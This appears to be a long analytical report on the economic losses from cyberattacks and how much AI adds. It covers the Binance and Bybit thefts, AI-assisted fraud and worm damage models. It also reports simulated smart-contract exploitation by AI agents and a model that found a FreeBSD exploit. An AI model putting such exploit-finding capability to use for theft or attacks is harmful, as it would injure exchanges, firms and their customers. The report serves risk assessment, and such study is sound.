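Companies could freeze so much because much of the stolen value was in stablecoins. Elliptic estimates the share at 54%, according to VOA's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*. A stablecoin is a digital coin whose issuer promises to keep it worth a fixed amount, such as one dollar. The issuer can usually block coins that a thief holds. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can block the 18,270 bitcoins the thieves took, worth about $1.4 billion at the next day's price.

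The thieves knew this and hurried to exchange their stablecoins for other coins. They exchanged about $786 million worth before the issuers acted. By Elliptic's figures, they had started with about $3.5 billion in stablecoins, so about $2.7 billion was left to freeze. The US Justice Department gives the same figure for the amount frozen. Gulf News' *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court* reports that the two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, froze this $2.7 billion, and that other companies' freezes brought the total to $2.85 billion.

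Freezing coins does not return them to their owner. Some issuers will release them only with a court's permission, according to Coin Insider's *Abu Dhabi Court Grants Binance $6.5 Billion Worldwide Freezing Order*. The Abu Dhabi order covers up to $6.5 billion, but Binance has not disclosed how much it has recovered. American courts have authorised the government to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the frozen coins. A judge typically then decides who has a legitimate claim to them, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency stolen* (2026).

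In the meantime, Binance has borne the entire loss. It committed $6.34 billion from company resources, an emergency reserve and an insurance fund, and by November 12 it had finished replacing its customers' coins. It bought the replacements with its own money, although some news reports state that it "recovered" 98% of the assets. If all the frozen coins come back, its loss will fall to about $3.49 billion. Customers lost access to their money for several days because Binance did not begin restoring withdrawals until November 1.

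Almost all of the $6.34 billion still exists, either in the thieves' wallets or frozen. The net loss is much smaller and consists mainly of the working hours of investigators, lawyers and engineers, and the trades that customers could not make. This loss excludes any harm the thieves may later do with the money. US officials say North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programme.

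Bitcoin's price fell by about 5% in response to the theft, to around $77,000, but soon stabilised. With about 20 million bitcoins in existence, the fall was a paper loss of roughly $80 billion, more than the amount stolen. Like a fall in share prices, this loss should be counted separately from the theft.

### Why the figures for the missing money differ

| Source | Billions of dollars | What the figure measures |
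|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, just after the theft | 2.4 | Coins that the thieves had moved beyond the reach of any issuer |
| Binance's two totals | 3.49 | Assets affected minus assets frozen or intercepted |
| Elliptic, in its study of the laundering | 3.28 | Coins in more than 950 wallets that the thieves control |
| Elliptic, November 9 | About 3 | Coins still at addresses linked to the theft |
| Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs | About 3 | What he expects North Korea to have kept |

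These figures measure different things at different times. The TRM figure is the lowest because it leaves out coins that an issuer could still have frozen. Elliptic's figures fall as coins leave the addresses it watches, which doesn't mean Binance got them back.

The analysts also start from different totals. TRM and Chainalysis count $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, according to KBC's *AI could increase cyber-heists, experts warn*. Elliptic counts $6.43 billion across eleven, according to VOA's *Elliptic analytics say North Korea launders stolen Binance funds*. The estimates also depend on when the coins are priced, since the market fell on the news. Subtracting the frozen assets from Elliptic's total leaves $3.58 billion, which is $0.3 billion more than Elliptic found in the thieves' wallets. Coins that Elliptic could no longer trace, laundering fees and falling prices could together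 explain the gap.

The best estimate of Binance's loss is $3.49 billion, provided that the frozen coins are returned. North Korea will gain less because it has to pay to launder the money. Carlsen, who investigated North Korean money laundering at the FBI, said in Head Topics' *트랙커트레이터 해킹과 TRM랩스의 AI 분석, 북한 가상자산 범죄 실태* that the country pays Chinese criminal networks 3–5% at each stage of laundering. If those fees totaled 30%, North Korea would keep $2.1 billion of $3 billion. Elliptic believes the thieves had probably converted very little of what they stole into ordinary money by November 9.

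### What AI contributed to the Binance theft

**Getting in**

On the day after the theft, Magalhaes saw no sign of AI, but Binance's report, published four days later, listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. The tool belonged to Binance, so the attackers didn't need a capable model of their own.

The report establishes that AI was involved in one step, but not how much difference the tool made. If the tool planned the move to the other two computers, it supplied skill. If it simply had wide access to Binance's systems, any badly secured administrative program might have served the attackers equally well. They already controlled one engineer's computer and had shown they were willing to wait months, so they might have found another way. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls, which suggests it considers access at least part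 of the problem.

AI played a different part in June. The engineer was looking for an AI coding tool, but any popular program would have worked as bait. Binance says people posed as recruiters and executives in the job interviews, but it does not mention deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice).

**Choosing targets.** Carlsen believes that AI has made North Korean hackers almost supernaturally good at finding targets. His opinion deserves some weight because he has followed them for nearly 20 years, but he was describing their work in general. The published details about Binance can be explained without AI. The attackers learned about the wallet team from the computer they infected in June, and the second engineer had listed his employer on a recruitment site.

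AI might instead help the group make more attempts. Carlsen guesses that only about 20 people carry out the core of North Korea's operations, and Binance stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. That is a lot of work for so few people, especially as they also attack other companies. AI would make it easier, but they could also have managed by reusing the same fake companies and messages.

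**Laundering.** By November 9, the thieves had moved coins through more than 20,000 wallets in over 65,000 transactions. Chainalysis, which had noticed the speed within a day, reported "laundering patterns we have not seen before" and concluded that the thieves were using automation.

Elliptic found evidence that the Binance attack was automated with ordinary scripts that people wrote and supervised, rather than with AI, according to CoinTurk's *Elliptic, Binance saldırısında yapay zeka izi bulunmadığını açıkladı*. When a transaction failed, the software often sent the same one again. Elliptic would expect an AI agent to work out why it had failed and try another route. The software also reused the same amounts and tested new routes with small sums before sending large ones.

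Elliptic's argument is good evidence that no AI agent managed the laundering from moment to moment. It is weaker evidence that the thieves used no AI at all, since a chatbot could have written the scripts without leaving a trace on a blockchain. Elliptic also leaves open whether people or software chose the six services that the thieves used to move coins between blockchains in a 100-minute period on October 30.

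The Binance case can be counted as a multibillion-dollar theft in which attackers used an AI tool, but the published evidence doesn't show that AI caused the loss.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, the same group had stolen more than a billion dollars from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, without any reported use of AI. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to TraderTraitor.

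According to Fortune (2026), the attackers first broke into the laptop of a software developer at the company whose platform Bybit used to manage its wallets. They then altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved what looked like a routine transfer from a cold wallet, and his approval gave the thieves control. Keeping the coins offline did not protect them because the people who could release them were shown false information.

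| | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen | About $1.5 billion | $6.3–6.4 billion |
| First way in | A supplier's developer | Binance's own engineers |
| What the attackers controlled | The information shown to the people approving a transfer | The service that signs transfers |
| What they took | Ether | Many coins, 54% of them stablecoins by value |
| Share frozen | About 3% | 44% |
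| Who covered the loss | Bybit, from reserves and loans from other crypto companies | Binance, from its own funds |
| Known use of AI | None | An internal AI tool, in one step |

The thieves took more than four times as much from Binance as from Bybit, but kept only about two and a half times as much. The Bybit wallet held customers' ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. The thieves laundered 499,000 ether in ten days, but took several months to turn the proceeds into ordinary money. Elliptic expects something similar with the Binance coins, so investigators may still have time to seize more of them.

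Both thefts depended on deceiving a few people who had access to pooled money. AI could make such deception cheaper, but it already cost very little compared with $1.5 billion. AI would matter more if it let less skilled groups carry out thefts that have so far required one of the best teams in the world.

Large thefts also make up much of the yearly totals. Payment Expert (2025) reports Chainalysis's estimate that thieves took more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $1.5 billion from Bybit. The largest theft was over 1,000 times the size of the median one, so the median was under $1.5 million. It would take more than 4,000 thefts of the median size to equal the one at Binance.

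### Losses from many small frauds

AI helps fraudsters most directly with impersonation. They can use it to imitate the voice of a victim's relative, hold a conversation in a language they don't speak, or appear on a video call as someone else. Another North Korean campaign, which the FBI calls FaceStealer, shows how this works and how easy it is to overstate AI's contribution.

The FaceStealer hackers took over people's messaging accounts and used them to invite the victims' contacts to video calls. The target saw a familiar face on the call, but then the sound failed or something else seemed to go wrong, and the supposed friend suggested a fix that installed malware. The hackers also recorded the target's face to use on the next target. They stole more than $400 million in 18 months, or about $270 million a year. At that rate, a single campaign would take nearly four years to steal $1 billion.

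Most of the impersonations in the FaceStealer scheme used stolen recordings of real people, according to the FBI advisory described in Coin Insider's *DOJ Moves on $1.2 Billion in Binance Hack Funds*. Headlines described it as a deepfake scheme, and the use of deepfakes is growing, but not all of the $400 million should be attributed to AI. Even the thefts that involved a deepfake might have succeeded with a recording.

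In its annual report for 2025, the FBI's complaint centre counted about 22,000 complaints connected to AI. These victims reported losing about $893 million, or about $40,000 each on average. That was about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses from all internet crime.

That share depends on what victims noticed and reported. Someone who fell for a well-written email can't know whether a chatbot wrote it, so the FBI must miss many cases. It will also wrongly count some cases as AI, since a victim of FaceStealer could easily mistake a stolen recording for a deepfake. It probably misses far more cases than it wrongly counts, because text is the cheapest thing to produce with AI and the hardest to recognise.

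GovAI's researchers multiplied the losses in FBI data by 3.8 to scale them up to the world economy. Doing the same with the American figure gives about $3.4 billion a year. This estimate assumes that fraudsters use AI as much elsewhere as in the United States, and leaves out victims who never report the fraud. Fraud in which AI played some part therefore very probably costs more than $1 billion a year worldwide.

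It is much less certain how much of that loss AI added. If the same fraudsters would have taken 80% as much without AI, it added about $700 million. If they would have taken only half as much, it added $1.7 billion. The complaints don't provide enough information to tell which estimate is closer.

Some defences don't depend on recognising AI. Before changing a supplier's bank details, a company can call the supplier on a number it already has on file and require a second person to approve the change. That stops a forged invoice whether a person or a model wrote it. The FBI also advises people to open their usual video-call program and enter the meeting code themselves rather than follow an unfamiliar link.

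### Flaws in contracts on blockchains

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules, for example to run a lending service. Like an exchange, it pools funds and makes payments that can't be reversed, but no employee has to approve a transfer. A thief who finds a flaw in the program may be able to empty it without deceiving anyone.

Researchers working with Anthropic tested how well AI agents could steal from smart contracts in *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025). They collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and had ten models attack copies of them in a simulator. Together, the models exploited 207 contracts and took about $550 million in simulated money.

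The models' training data could have included descriptions of many of those attacks. A fairer test used 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after March 1, 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million. The total was much lower partly because there were fewer contracts. It also depends heavily on whether the sample includes a few contracts that hold a lot of money.

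The researchers then ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws and took $3,694 by exploiting them in simulation. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or about $1.22 each. A thief would therefore have made about $200, before accounting for labor and the cost of laundering the money.

These models are now about a year old, and newer ones are much better at finding flaws, so the same search would probably be more profitable today. But a thief can't take more money than a contract holds, however good the model is. At about $1,850 per flaw, stealing $1 billion would take more than 500,000 flaws. A loss of that size would have to come from one of the few contracts that hold very large sums, where people have the strongest reason to look for flaws before a thief does. Developers can run the same search before a contract goes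 live, which matters because many contracts are difficult or impossible to change afterwards.

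## Self-spreading malware

A worm can cause a billion dollars in damage without reaching anything valuable, whereas a thief can take that much at once only from a system that controls it. The worm copies itself to hundreds of thousands of machines, and every owner then has to repair a machine or manage without it. Two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did this in 2017. These attacks are evidence of what a worm can cost but not of what AI adds, because no AI model at the time could have written the exploit they used.

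### One leaked exploit, two worms

Large worms used to be common. Johansmeyer's 2024 list of major worms has 13 from 1999 to 2004, several of them written by lone hackers. One of these, ILOVEYOU, reached about 50 million computers. Starting in 2003, Microsoft responded with email filters, regular patches and a settings change that raised the share of Windows XP users with up-to-date systems from 5% to 90%. The list has two more worms from 2007 and 2008, then none until 2017.

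The 2017 worms began with an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). NSA analysts had spent nearly a year finding a flaw in Windows and writing the exploit, known as EternalBlue, which the agency used for spying for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it along with other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14. Before the patch, about 400 million computers were vulnerable to it, according to Halstead and Righetti's GovAI report on worms.

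North Korean hackers released WannaCry on May 12. The worm carried ransomware and infected some 230,000 machines in about seven hours. The victims included English hospitals and the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, where it reached 90% of systems. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found that the worm looked for a certain web address and stopped encrypting files if the address existed. He registered the address for a small fee, which ended most of the damage. Nobody knows why the worm had this kill switch, but Hutchins suspects that WannaCry escaped before its makers finished it.

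WannaCry also made little money for its makers. They could not tell which victims had paid, few victims paid, and the ransom accounts received only about $250,000. If the damage was at least $1 billion, as the estimates below suggest, victims lost at least $4,000 for every dollar the attackers collected. North Korea has earned far more from targeted thefts such as the one at Bybit.

Russian hackers released NotPetya on June 27 to damage Ukraine. They had broken into the maker of an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. The worm showed a ransom demand, but paying would not have recovered the data. A Ukrainian official said it wiped 10% of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery. It spread only within an organisation's network, so almost all its victims had some connection to the accounting program. These included foreign companies with Ukrainian offices. The shipping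 company Maersk had the program on a single computer in Ukraine and came close to losing all its data worldwide. One essential copy survived because a power cut had disconnected Maersk's machine in Ghana. NotPetya also hit many companies in Russia.

### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

Early damage estimates for worms are almost useless. At a 2003 congressional hearing, estimates for one worm, SoBig, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. For NotPetya, there is one academic study with a published method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). Halstead and Righetti use it as their main evidence.

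Crosignani and colleagues added up the direct losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine that the worm had hit, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared the firms' customers with similar companies that had no link to a victim, and found that the customers' revenue had fallen short by $7.3 billion. The total is $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars, and four fifths of it fell on companies that the worm never infected.

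The $7.3 billion is a gross figure. It doesn't subtract sales that went to rivals or came back later, as in the bakery example, or the money companies saved on materials by selling less. But the study also leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, even though about 75% of the infected machines were in Ukraine. Correcting for that omission, and for the lower cost of an infection in a poorer country, raises the total to about $17 billion.

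Halstead and Righetti also extrapolated from Ukraine's losses, which its finance minister had put at 0.5% of national output, or about $560 million. That is about $1,100 for each of some 500,000 infected machines. They scaled this cost by each country's income per person, so that an infected computer in Germany counts as much as 17 in Ukraine, and arrived at $2.6 billion worldwide. The head of Ukraine's cyber police described such figures as "rather arbitrary calculations", and Halstead and Righetti give this method little weight. They settle on about $10 billion for NotPetya, which is a fair order-of-magnitude estimate, though the net loss was probably smaller.

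The WannaCry figure is weaker. For an upper limit, they assumed that each infection cost as much as one by NotPetya:

230,000 infections × $17,000 ≈ $4 billion

The true cost was probably lower, because WannaCry left more of each computer intact. For a lower figure, they started with a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million, and scaled it up to roughly $1 billion worldwide using several assumptions they call highly subjective. The British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. If losses were the same share of the world economy as of the health service's budget, the £6 million figure would imply worldwide losses of $4.4 billion, and the £92 million figure would imply $68 billion. The range of $1 to 4 billion for WannaCry is therefore mostly a matter of judgement.

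### If nothing had stopped WannaCry

Both worms did much less harm than they could have. WannaCry had a kill switch, and NotPetya stayed inside networks. A patch had been available for two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya. To estimate the cost without these limits, Halstead and Righetti imagined a WannaCry with no kill switch, released in 2017 against computers that nobody had patched.

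The number of infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. If that had continued for *t* hours after the first seven,

infections = 230,000 × 2<sup>t/1.2</sup>

They took $2 billion as the actual damage, or about $8,700 per infected machine, and assumed that every further infection would cost the same.

| Extra hours of spread | Computers infected | Nominal damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230,000 | $2 billion |
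| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion |
| 6 | 8 million | $66 billion |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion |

(A doubling time of exactly 1.2 hours gives 74 million infections after ten hours, so the 78 million evidently comes from a slightly shorter doubling time.) The number in the last row exceeds the 400 million computers that were vulnerable to EternalBlue.

Halstead and Righetti do not believe the figures in the lower rows. As a worm spreads, owners disconnect their machines and install patches. The worm also finds fewer and fewer uninfected machines, so its growth slows once it has infected a third to a half of those it can infect. The cost per machine should fall too. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may have to close anyway, so losing the rest adds much less to the damage. Technicians who have worked out how to clean one network can also clean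 the next the same way. For these reasons, they find damage above $100 billion less plausible, and damage above $200 billion less plausible still.

Running out of machines to infect would have slowed the malware only modestly in the first ten hours. In a standard epidemic model with 400 million vulnerable machines, the estimated number of infections after ten hours falls from 78 million to about 65 million, although the 13-hour estimate falls by half. The case against the $674 billion estimate therefore depends on how quickly owners would have reacted and how much each infection would have cost.

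Two other estimates extrapolate from NotPetya's damage in Ukraine. Ukraine's minister claimed that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its output. The same share of world output would have been $408 billion, but the minister's claim is unverified. An official said that NotPetya destroyed 5% of Ukraine's computers. If a worm had destroyed 5% of the world's two billion computers, and each cost $500 to replace, the bill would have been $50 billion. (Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, but their own inputs multiply to $50 billion.) The $50 billion leaves out all lost business, so it is probably too low.

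### The Bashe scenarios

In 2019, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published three scenarios for a ransomware attack called Bashe. A criminal syndicate emails the ransomware to companies, and it spreads through each company's network and on to the company's contacts. In the worst scenario, it also deletes backups. Lloyd's considered the scenarios unlikely but plausible.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
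| Share of the world's devices running the targeted systems | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers encrypted | 30 million | About 60 million | About 73 million |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

Ransoms make up only $1 to 2 billion of these totals. Most of the direct loss is output that companies could not produce or sell.

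The X1 scenario has nearly as many infected computers as the ten-hour extrapolation, but costs less than a third as much. Almost all of the difference comes from the cost per machine, which is about $2,600 in the Lloyd's scenario and $8,700 in the extrapolation. At the Lloyd's cost per machine, the extrapolation's 78 million infections would cost about $200 billion.

It is hard to say which price is better, because Lloyd's does not fully explain its own. Halstead and Righetti could not find out what its estimates of lost revenue were based on. Lloyd's also assumes that the indirect loss is less than half the direct loss, whereas in the NotPetya study it was four times the direct loss. The study's ratio may be too high for a worm that hits companies of every size, because firms big enough to report their losses probably have more customers depending on them than a typical victim does. But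 Lloyd's ratio could easily be too low. Its assumption that the program reaches about 15% of the computers in a typical infected company could also be too low, since WannaCry and NotPetya sometimes reached 90%.

Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper limit on the damage from a worm released today. This is a reasonable planning figure, but no observed worm has cost even a tenth as much.

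### The rare exploits that worms need

EternalBlue worked on a great many computers, needed no action by the victim and gave the attacker nearly complete control. These features seldom occur together. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit that has them an elite exploit if it works on more than 10 million systems.

They argue that making the exploit is the hardest part of creating a destructive worm, and decent evidence supports this. Brokers who supply governments pay between $1 million and $7 million for such an exploit, and the price would be far lower if thousands of hackers could make one. The only two major worms since 2009 appeared within about ten weeks of the leak. Elite exploits were scarce even for states. Russia and North Korea may have had none, or may have had some and been unwilling to reveal them in an attack that everyone would study.

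But building such a worm took more than the exploit. Once the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue, any hacker could use it, and many presumably wanted to. Yet no lone hacker or criminal gang managed a comparable worm before most owners had patched their computers. Even North Korea's professional hackers made serious mistakes. An AI model that supplied only the exploit might therefore leave amateurs unable to build the rest of the worm, though a model good enough to write such exploits would probably be good at the other programming too.

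### How the risk model works

Halstead and Righetti divide possible attackers into five classes by the people and money they can put into one operation. For each class they estimate three probabilities over a year: that a member could make an elite exploit, that a member who had one could do the rest of the work, and that at least one member would be willing to release the worm. Multiplying the three gives *p*, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of at least one attack from any class is then

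1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>4</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>5</sub>)

and multiplying this by the damage gives the expected annual loss. If the chance is 20% and the damage would be $10 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, even though most years would bring no loss at all. The model covers only the first major worm, because that attack might lead either to better security or to imitators.

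The next table gives their estimates assuming no further progress in AI, followed by the median answers of the cybersecurity experts and the forecasters they surveyed.

| Class of attacker | Estimated number | Could make the exploit (authors / experts / forecasters) | Could do the rest | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1 million | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% | 99 / 90 / 99% |
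| Professional hacker working alone | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% | 85 / 85 / 99% |
| Team of ten, such as a criminal gang | 100–1,000 | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% | 4 / 60 / 90% |
| Team of 100, as in North Korea or Iran | 10–50 | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% | 4 / 57 / 18% |
| Team of 1,000, as in the United States, China or Russia | About 5 | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% | 3 / 35 / 5% |

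Going by these figures, only states can currently make a worm, and they mostly don't want to because it could damage their own economies and allies. A good exploit is also usually more useful to them for spying. If AI gave the people in the first two rows the ability to make a worm, the attackers with the least reason to hold back would have it.

The forecasters and the authors disagree most about criminal gangs. The forecasters thought it 90% likely that at least one gang would be willing to release a destructive worm, and the authors thought it 4% likely. The authors point out that gangs could have done so between 1998 and 2008 but never did. A worm brings a gang far more police attention than a targeted attack, and leaves it with thousands of small ransoms to negotiate. The Ukrainian criminals behind Conficker, which infected about 10 million machines in 2008, became so notorious that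 they never used it for a major attack. This history supports the low estimate for gangs that want money, but it is less reassuring about terrorist groups, which belong to the same class.

### The historical rate

Between 2009 and 2025, two destructive worms each cost at least $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti calculate a rate of about 13% a year from this. Damage over the period totaled $11 billion, an average of somewhat under $1 billion a year.

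However, both worms used the same leaked exploit and came in the same year, so only one year in 17, or about 6%, had a major worm. With so few events, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

We can still roughly check the table against the record. Multiplying the median answers gives a yearly chance of a major worm of about 4% for the authors, 26% for the forecasters and 38% for the experts. (Halstead and Righetti simulate the full range of each estimate, so their own results differ somewhat.) No such worm appeared in the eight years from 2018 to 2025. The probability of that would be only 2% if the yearly chance had been 38% throughout, 9% if it had been 26%, and 71% if it had been 4%. The experts' combined answers are therefore hard to believe, mainly because they thought the most capable states so willing. They also gave North Korea's class only a 55% chance of building a worm around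 an exploit somebody else had made, which North Korea did in 2017.

### The survey and its results

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. They invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 on average. Thirteen forecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded to the first wave, in July and August 2025. All 13 forecasters answered again in the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, but only four experts did.

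Respondents imagined the same advance in AI as in the survey's questions on release policies. In this scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that a quarter of professional hackers working alone can write elite exploits in three months of full-time work using the best models, which are open-weight and have no safeguards. Respondents then estimated how likely and how costly destructive worms would be in 2026, with and without this advance.

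| | Without the advance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, median expert | About 12% | 41% |
| Same, median forecaster | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected loss from all destructive worms in the year, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Same, median forecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion |

So the chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled. The risk model gives a smaller increase in dollars. Halstead and Righetti entered the estimates of ability and willingness into the model and assumed damage between $1 billion and $150 billion. The imagined advance then added roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected loss from the first major worm. For example, an extra 5% chance each year of a $50 billion worm would add $2.5 billion a year.

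The dollar figures in the last two rows of the table are much too high to take literally. Even without the advance, they are at least ten times the historical average. Smaller worms can't explain this, because a few large events should account for most of the damage. The gap comes partly from the extreme end of the range. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026. If a typical loss in that range is $3 trillion, this chance alone adds nearly $3 billion to the expected loss. The authors' own upper limit for a single worm is $150 billion.

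Halstead and Righetti also find these baseline figures implausible and put more weight on their other methods. The ratios are probably more reliable than the absolute figures, since someone who exaggerates the danger of worms in general may do so equally in both columns. If the annual probability tripled from 6%, a major worm would occur about every five or six years instead of every 17.

### How much the estimates can bear

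The second wave had four experts, so one person changing their mind could move the median a lot. It was also a convenience sample, made up of experts the researchers could easily reach. Nobody will ever score most of the answers, because they concern an imaginary study and a year in which its findings did not come true. Good forecasters have earned their reputations on questions with known outcomes.

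Respondents had all read a 16-page version of the paper. It left out the paper's own probabilities so as not to influence their numbers. But it still argued that worms are dangerous and told respondents which facts to consider, and some of the experts had commented on earlier drafts. The respondents' agreement that elite exploits are the main obstacle is therefore not independent support for the idea. The paper then adjusted some of its own estimates, where it had little evidence, to bring them roughly into line with the survey. That was sensible, but it means that the closeness of the two sets of estimates proves little.

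The model could understate the danger considerably because it multiplies the chance that a randomly chosen member of a class is able by the chance that at least one member is willing. This works if all members are equally able, as the authors assume, but in the imagined scenario they are not. If a quarter of 10,000 professional hackers can make an elite exploit, it is close to certain that somebody is able. The risk then depends on whether any of those 2,500 people can do the rest of the attack and wants to. Multiplying by 25% treats the whole class as one person. The authors acknowledge that they should probably have included the number of attackers as a separate term.

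Defences have improved since 2017, which could limit the damage. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 computer that WannaCry had infected. Security software now looks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious programs, so a machine that suddenly tries to contact thousands of others may set off an alarm. An attacker would probably need a chain of three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone. The authors therefore treat $150 billion as an upper limit rather than a typical result. They also acknowledge that outsiders can't know how well these defences would hold, because the best attack methods are secret.

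Elite exploits may already be getting less scarce. By a preliminary count, a Google database of zero-day exploits that attackers had used includes about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five from 2025 alone. An AI model did the analysis without an outside check. The known developers were states, companies that sell to states, and one prize-winning researcher, with no ordinary criminals among them.

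The estimates also leave out worms that don't rely on an elite exploit. OODA Loop's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* reports that University of Toronto researchers have built a prototype AI-driven worm that patching a single flaw would not stop. According to Scientific American, the prototype has existed only in an isolated virtual environment.

Respondents' forecasts of AI progress are the most outdated part of the survey. The median expert expected AI to reach the level described in the survey in 2032, and the median forecaster expected it in 2030, though the report's summary gives 2031 and 2029. Claude Mythos Preview came out only months after the survey closed. Anthropic reports that the model found a way to take full control of machines running FreeBSD, an operating system used on some servers, without any action by the victim. This exploit had every feature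 of an elite one except reach, because too few machines run FreeBSD. An expert team with a very large computing budget produced the result, and nobody outside the company has verified it, so it doesn't establish that a quarter of ordinary professionals could do the same.

Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. They find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview and without safeguards would meet their condition. No such model is known to exist, and Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models at writing exploits. But if the lag AISI estimated persists, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra in early 2027, and the owners of old machines would have about three years less to replace them than the forecasters expected.

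## Stoppages of companies, suppliers and power grids

A worm can do a billion dollars of damage by infecting many organisations. An attack on a single company can cost as much if the company is large, stays shut for weeks and has thousands of suppliers and customers that can't operate without it.

### The stoppage formula

The loss from a stoppage is roughly

days to restore × (victim's loss per day + number of dependents × average loss per dependent per day) + cost of repair

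A dependent is any organisation that loses money because the victim has stopped operating. Each day, the victim loses less than a day's sales, because a closed factory doesn't buy materials such as steel, but more than a day's profit, because it still pays rent and wages.

The formula is too simple because it treats every day alike. In May 2025, ransomware stopped Peter Green Chilled, a British distributor of refrigerated food. Almost a week later, a customer, the food brand The Black Farmer, still had fresh products stuck in the distributor's warehouses, according to Computer Weekly's *Retail cyber attacks hit food distributor Peter Green Chilled*. The brand's founder expected to throw them away if they did not move within a couple of days, and thought he could lose up to £100,000. A two-day stoppage might have cost him almost nothing. Factories that keep few spare parts face a similar deadline,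 and the pressure helps attackers who want a ransom.

### Jaguar Land Rover

In late August 2025, hackers broke into the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which shut down its computer systems. Its British factories stopped production for five weeks from September 1. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a non-profit that measures the cost of British cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy about £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion), more than any earlier cyberattack in the country's history.

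The CMC adds up six kinds of cost, including the victim's lost business, incident response, system rebuilding and supply chain interruption. It then estimates how many people the incident affected and uses both numbers to rate it on a five-point scale (Infosecurity Magazine, *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*). The CMC rated the JLR hack a Category 3.

More than half of the loss fell on JLR itself, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The rest fell on more than 5,000 other organisations. If we split the loss evenly for simplicity, and count repairs as part of JLR's daily loss, the formula gives

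35 days × (£27 million + 5,000 × £5,400) ≈ £1.9 billion

This calculation works backwards from the CMC's total, so it does not test the estimate. But it shows how an average loss of only £5,400 a day can double the total cost when 5,000 organisations bear it. Losses will vary widely around this average, because a firm that makes parts only for JLR could lose nearly all its income while a haulier with other customers loses little. On these figures, restarting production two weeks earlier would have saved about £760 million, or somewhat less if the repairs had still cost the same.

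Suppliers also had trouble collecting money that JLR already owed them. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (September 25, 2025), JLR said it had increased its capacity to process invoices and was clearing a backlog of payments to suppliers. It said it was also restarting the centre that sends spare parts to dealers around the world. The stoppage therefore also hurt drivers who needed repairs and the dealers that sold JLR's cars.

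The CMC's estimate of £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) was partly a forecast, because the CMC made it in October 2025 and did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. According to Rowe's *Jaguar Land Rover cyber loss put at £2 billion*, the CMC warned that the cost could be higher if the attack had seriously affected the systems that run factory equipment, or if the restart took longer than expected. The net loss to the world was probably smaller, since some buyers will have waited for their cars and others will have bought from a competitor.

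Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose collective of hackers. Nobody has established that AI played any part in it.

### Change Healthcare

A company that handles payments between other organizations can have far more dependents than a carmaker. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth, carries claims and payments between insurers, hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. Ransomware halted its operations on February 21, 2024. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, as its chief executive confirmed to Congress, but some services stayed down for weeks afterwards.

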